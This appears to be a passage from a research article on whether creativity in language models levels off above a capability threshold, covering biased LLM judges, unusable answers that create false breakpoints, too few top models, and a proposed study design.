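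They also had a judge rate 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. They counted every human plot as creative and every model's plot as uncreative, which is crude. The judge's rating counted as "creative" if it gave a plot at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all by people, so the judge was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Much of this failure comes from the cutoff, because in the main comparison people's plots averaged 2.69 and the models' plots 2.02, a difference of about one standard deviation. But the judge could not distinguish accepted research papers from rejected ones at all (2.84 to 2.85).

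Other judges give higher scores to text by models. Beaty and colleagues describe a set of short stories in which people gave the human stories an average of 2.93 and GPT-4's 2.94. A GPT judge gave the human stories 3.09 and GPT-4's 3.92. The open judge that Beaty and colleagues trained reduced this gap from 0.83 to 0.51.

A judge's constant preference for models wouldn't matter much in a study that compares only models, but a preference that varies with capability would. For example, a judge that rewards polished prose could give nearly all strong models high scores, leaving little room to see further gains in originality, and the result would look like a plateau.

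Human ratings are therefore the better standard, though people also disagree about creativity. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) had creative writing experts evaluate short stories and found that language models could not assess creativity as the experts did. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 200 stories, half of them written by models, and found clear limitations in the automatic methods.

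### Unusable answers and false breakpoints

People who don't try score low on both tests, which can produce a false threshold, as the disturbance simulation showed. Language models sometimes refuse a request or answer in a format that the scoring program can't read. Giving these answers zero points lowers both the capability and creativity scores, which can produce a false threshold in the same way.

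Suppose five models are equally creative and would all score 50 if every answer counted. The two weakest often get the format wrong.

| Capability without errors | Unusable answers | Measured capability | Measured creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 24 | 30 |
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 70 | 0% | 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 0% | 80 | 50 |

Measured creativity rises with capability up to a capability score of 60 and then levels off, even though the models are equally creative. The rise occurs because models below 60 make formatting errors that lower their creativity scores.

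Leaving out unusable answers removes this effect but can make a weak model look better than it is if the model fails mostly on difficult prompts. *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, for example, drops any list with fewer than seven valid nouns. Researchers should therefore report the rate of unusable answers separately and check whether the bend remains when they leave out models with many of them.

Scoring programs can fail too. Beaty and colleagues found that 23 of the 35 programs they used to read judges' verdicts recorded a zero when they couldn't find a score, or picked up an unrelated number. The error affected only 0.32 percent of ratings, and they corrected it. They also excluded 32 model-dataset combinations with unusable answers, which didn't change their main results. These problems seem minor in AGC-Bench, but they could be serious in a study with many small or old models, which a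 threshold test needs to cover the lower end of the range.

Models have an advantage over people as test subjects because a researcher can read a model's failed answers, correct the instructions and run the test again. A psychologist usually can't tell whether a human participant tried.

### Too few models at the top

Suppose a researcher tests 80 independent models whose capability and creativity follow bell curves and are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.6. The researcher then compares the 20 most capable models with the other 60.

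The 20 strongest models differ less in capability than the whole sample. Their standard deviation is 0.49 of the original one, so the range restriction formula gives an expected correlation of

0.6 × 0.49 / √(0.64 + 0.36 × 0.49²) = 0.35.

The correlation between intelligence and creativity is 0.35 among the top 20 models and 0.48 among the other 60. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.68, so the result is compatible both with no relation at the top and with a stronger one than in the whole sample.

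A correlation among 20 models has to reach 0.44 to be statistically significant. About two thirds of such studies would therefore find no significant correlation among the strongest models, while nearly all would find one among the rest. Researchers could easily mistake this difference for a threshold.

A real plateau would also be hard to confirm. Even if the correlation were 0.48 in the lower group and exactly zero in the upper one, the difference would just miss significance (p = 0.06). Relatedness among the models adds more uncertainty. If it reduced their effective number in the same proportion as for the 80 models in the earlier example, the 20 strongest would count as about six independent models, and the confidence interval around 0.35 would run from roughly −0.65 to 0.90.

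Comparing slopes avoids range restriction but still requires a large sample. If creativity stops rising with intelligence in the top quarter of models and the overall correlation is 0.6, an ordinary test at the correct breakpoint would need about 115 independent models to detect the change 80 percent of the time. If the slope only falls by half, as in a weak threshold, the test would need about 660. A study that has to search for the breakpoint would need more.

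### A design for a better test

These problems suggest a study with the following steps:

1. *Choose families of models trained alike at many sizes.* Within a family, the training data and methods should be the same, so that differences in capability don't also reflect a different developer's choices. The study should include several families, with many models on both sides of any suspected threshold. Saved copies from different stages of training can add more levels of capability, but they are even more closely related than models of different sizes.

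2. *Measure reasoning and knowledge separately.* The letter-string puzzles in AGC-Bench are suitable for reasoning, and MMLU-Pro is a reasonable measure of knowledge. If Guilford's explanation of the triangle, a shortage of information, also applies to models, the limit on creativity should depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Neither measure should share questions or scoring methods with the creativity tests.

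3. *Have people rate originality.* Several experts should rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and they should also rate its usefulness. The tasks should include stories, designs and hypotheses, since a result for one may not apply to the others. Each model should answer every prompt several times, and its variety should have a separate score. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.68 and the average of ten has 0.81. An LLM judge could extend the study to more answers if its ratings match the experts' equally well for weak and strong models.

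4. *Publish the analysis plan before collecting the data.* The plan should compare a straight line, a smooth curve and two joined lines, and say how large a change in slope would matter. It should also fix the treatment of unusable answers and outliers. The model with two joined lines should pay a penalty for choosing its breakpoint. To allow for relatedness, researchers can fit each model to all families but one and check how well it predicts the family they left out. A breakpoint that helps predict new families is much stronger evidence than one that only improves the fit to old ones.

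5. *Test necessity separately.* The researcher should check whether the corner for low capability and high creativity is emptier than in simulated data with the same correlation, distributions and families, but no ceiling. This part needs many weak models. Researchers can also look for an exception deliberately, by training a small model to write highly original stories. One that succeeded with new prompts, and without copying from its training data, would count against the strict claim that high general capability is necessary.

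### Changing capability directly

Even a well-designed comparison of existing models would only show how capability and creativity are correlated. To test whether raising capability makes a model more creative, researchers can change its training and measure both abilities before and after. They can't run this experiment on people, because they can't raise a person's IQ from 120 to 140.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* compares five models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Their average score on the Divergent Association Task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but their lists became much more alike, with the number of different words across 40 lists falling from 296 to 97. If stronger models usually receive more of this training, their variety could level off or fall even if greater capability does not cause this.

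To separate the effects of capability and post-training, researchers could train copies of a model to several levels of capability, then give only some copies at each level the same post-training. If creativity levels off in both groups as capability rises, post-training can't be the whole explanation. If it levels off only in the post-trained copies, post-training is at least partly responsible. Researchers would need to give the other copies example answers to continue instead of instructions, since those copies might otherwise score badly just because they didn't follow the instructions.

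How researchers raise capability also matters. Additional training on mathematics might improve a model's reasoning without improving its stories, while training on a wider range of text might improve both. A plateau that appears at the same level of capability after different kinds of training would be good evidence that greater capability itself no longer improves creativity.

Researchers can afford such experiments mainly with small models. A threshold might lie far above the level of these models, where only a few companies could run the experiment. Finding no plateau among small models would therefore not rule one out among the strongest.
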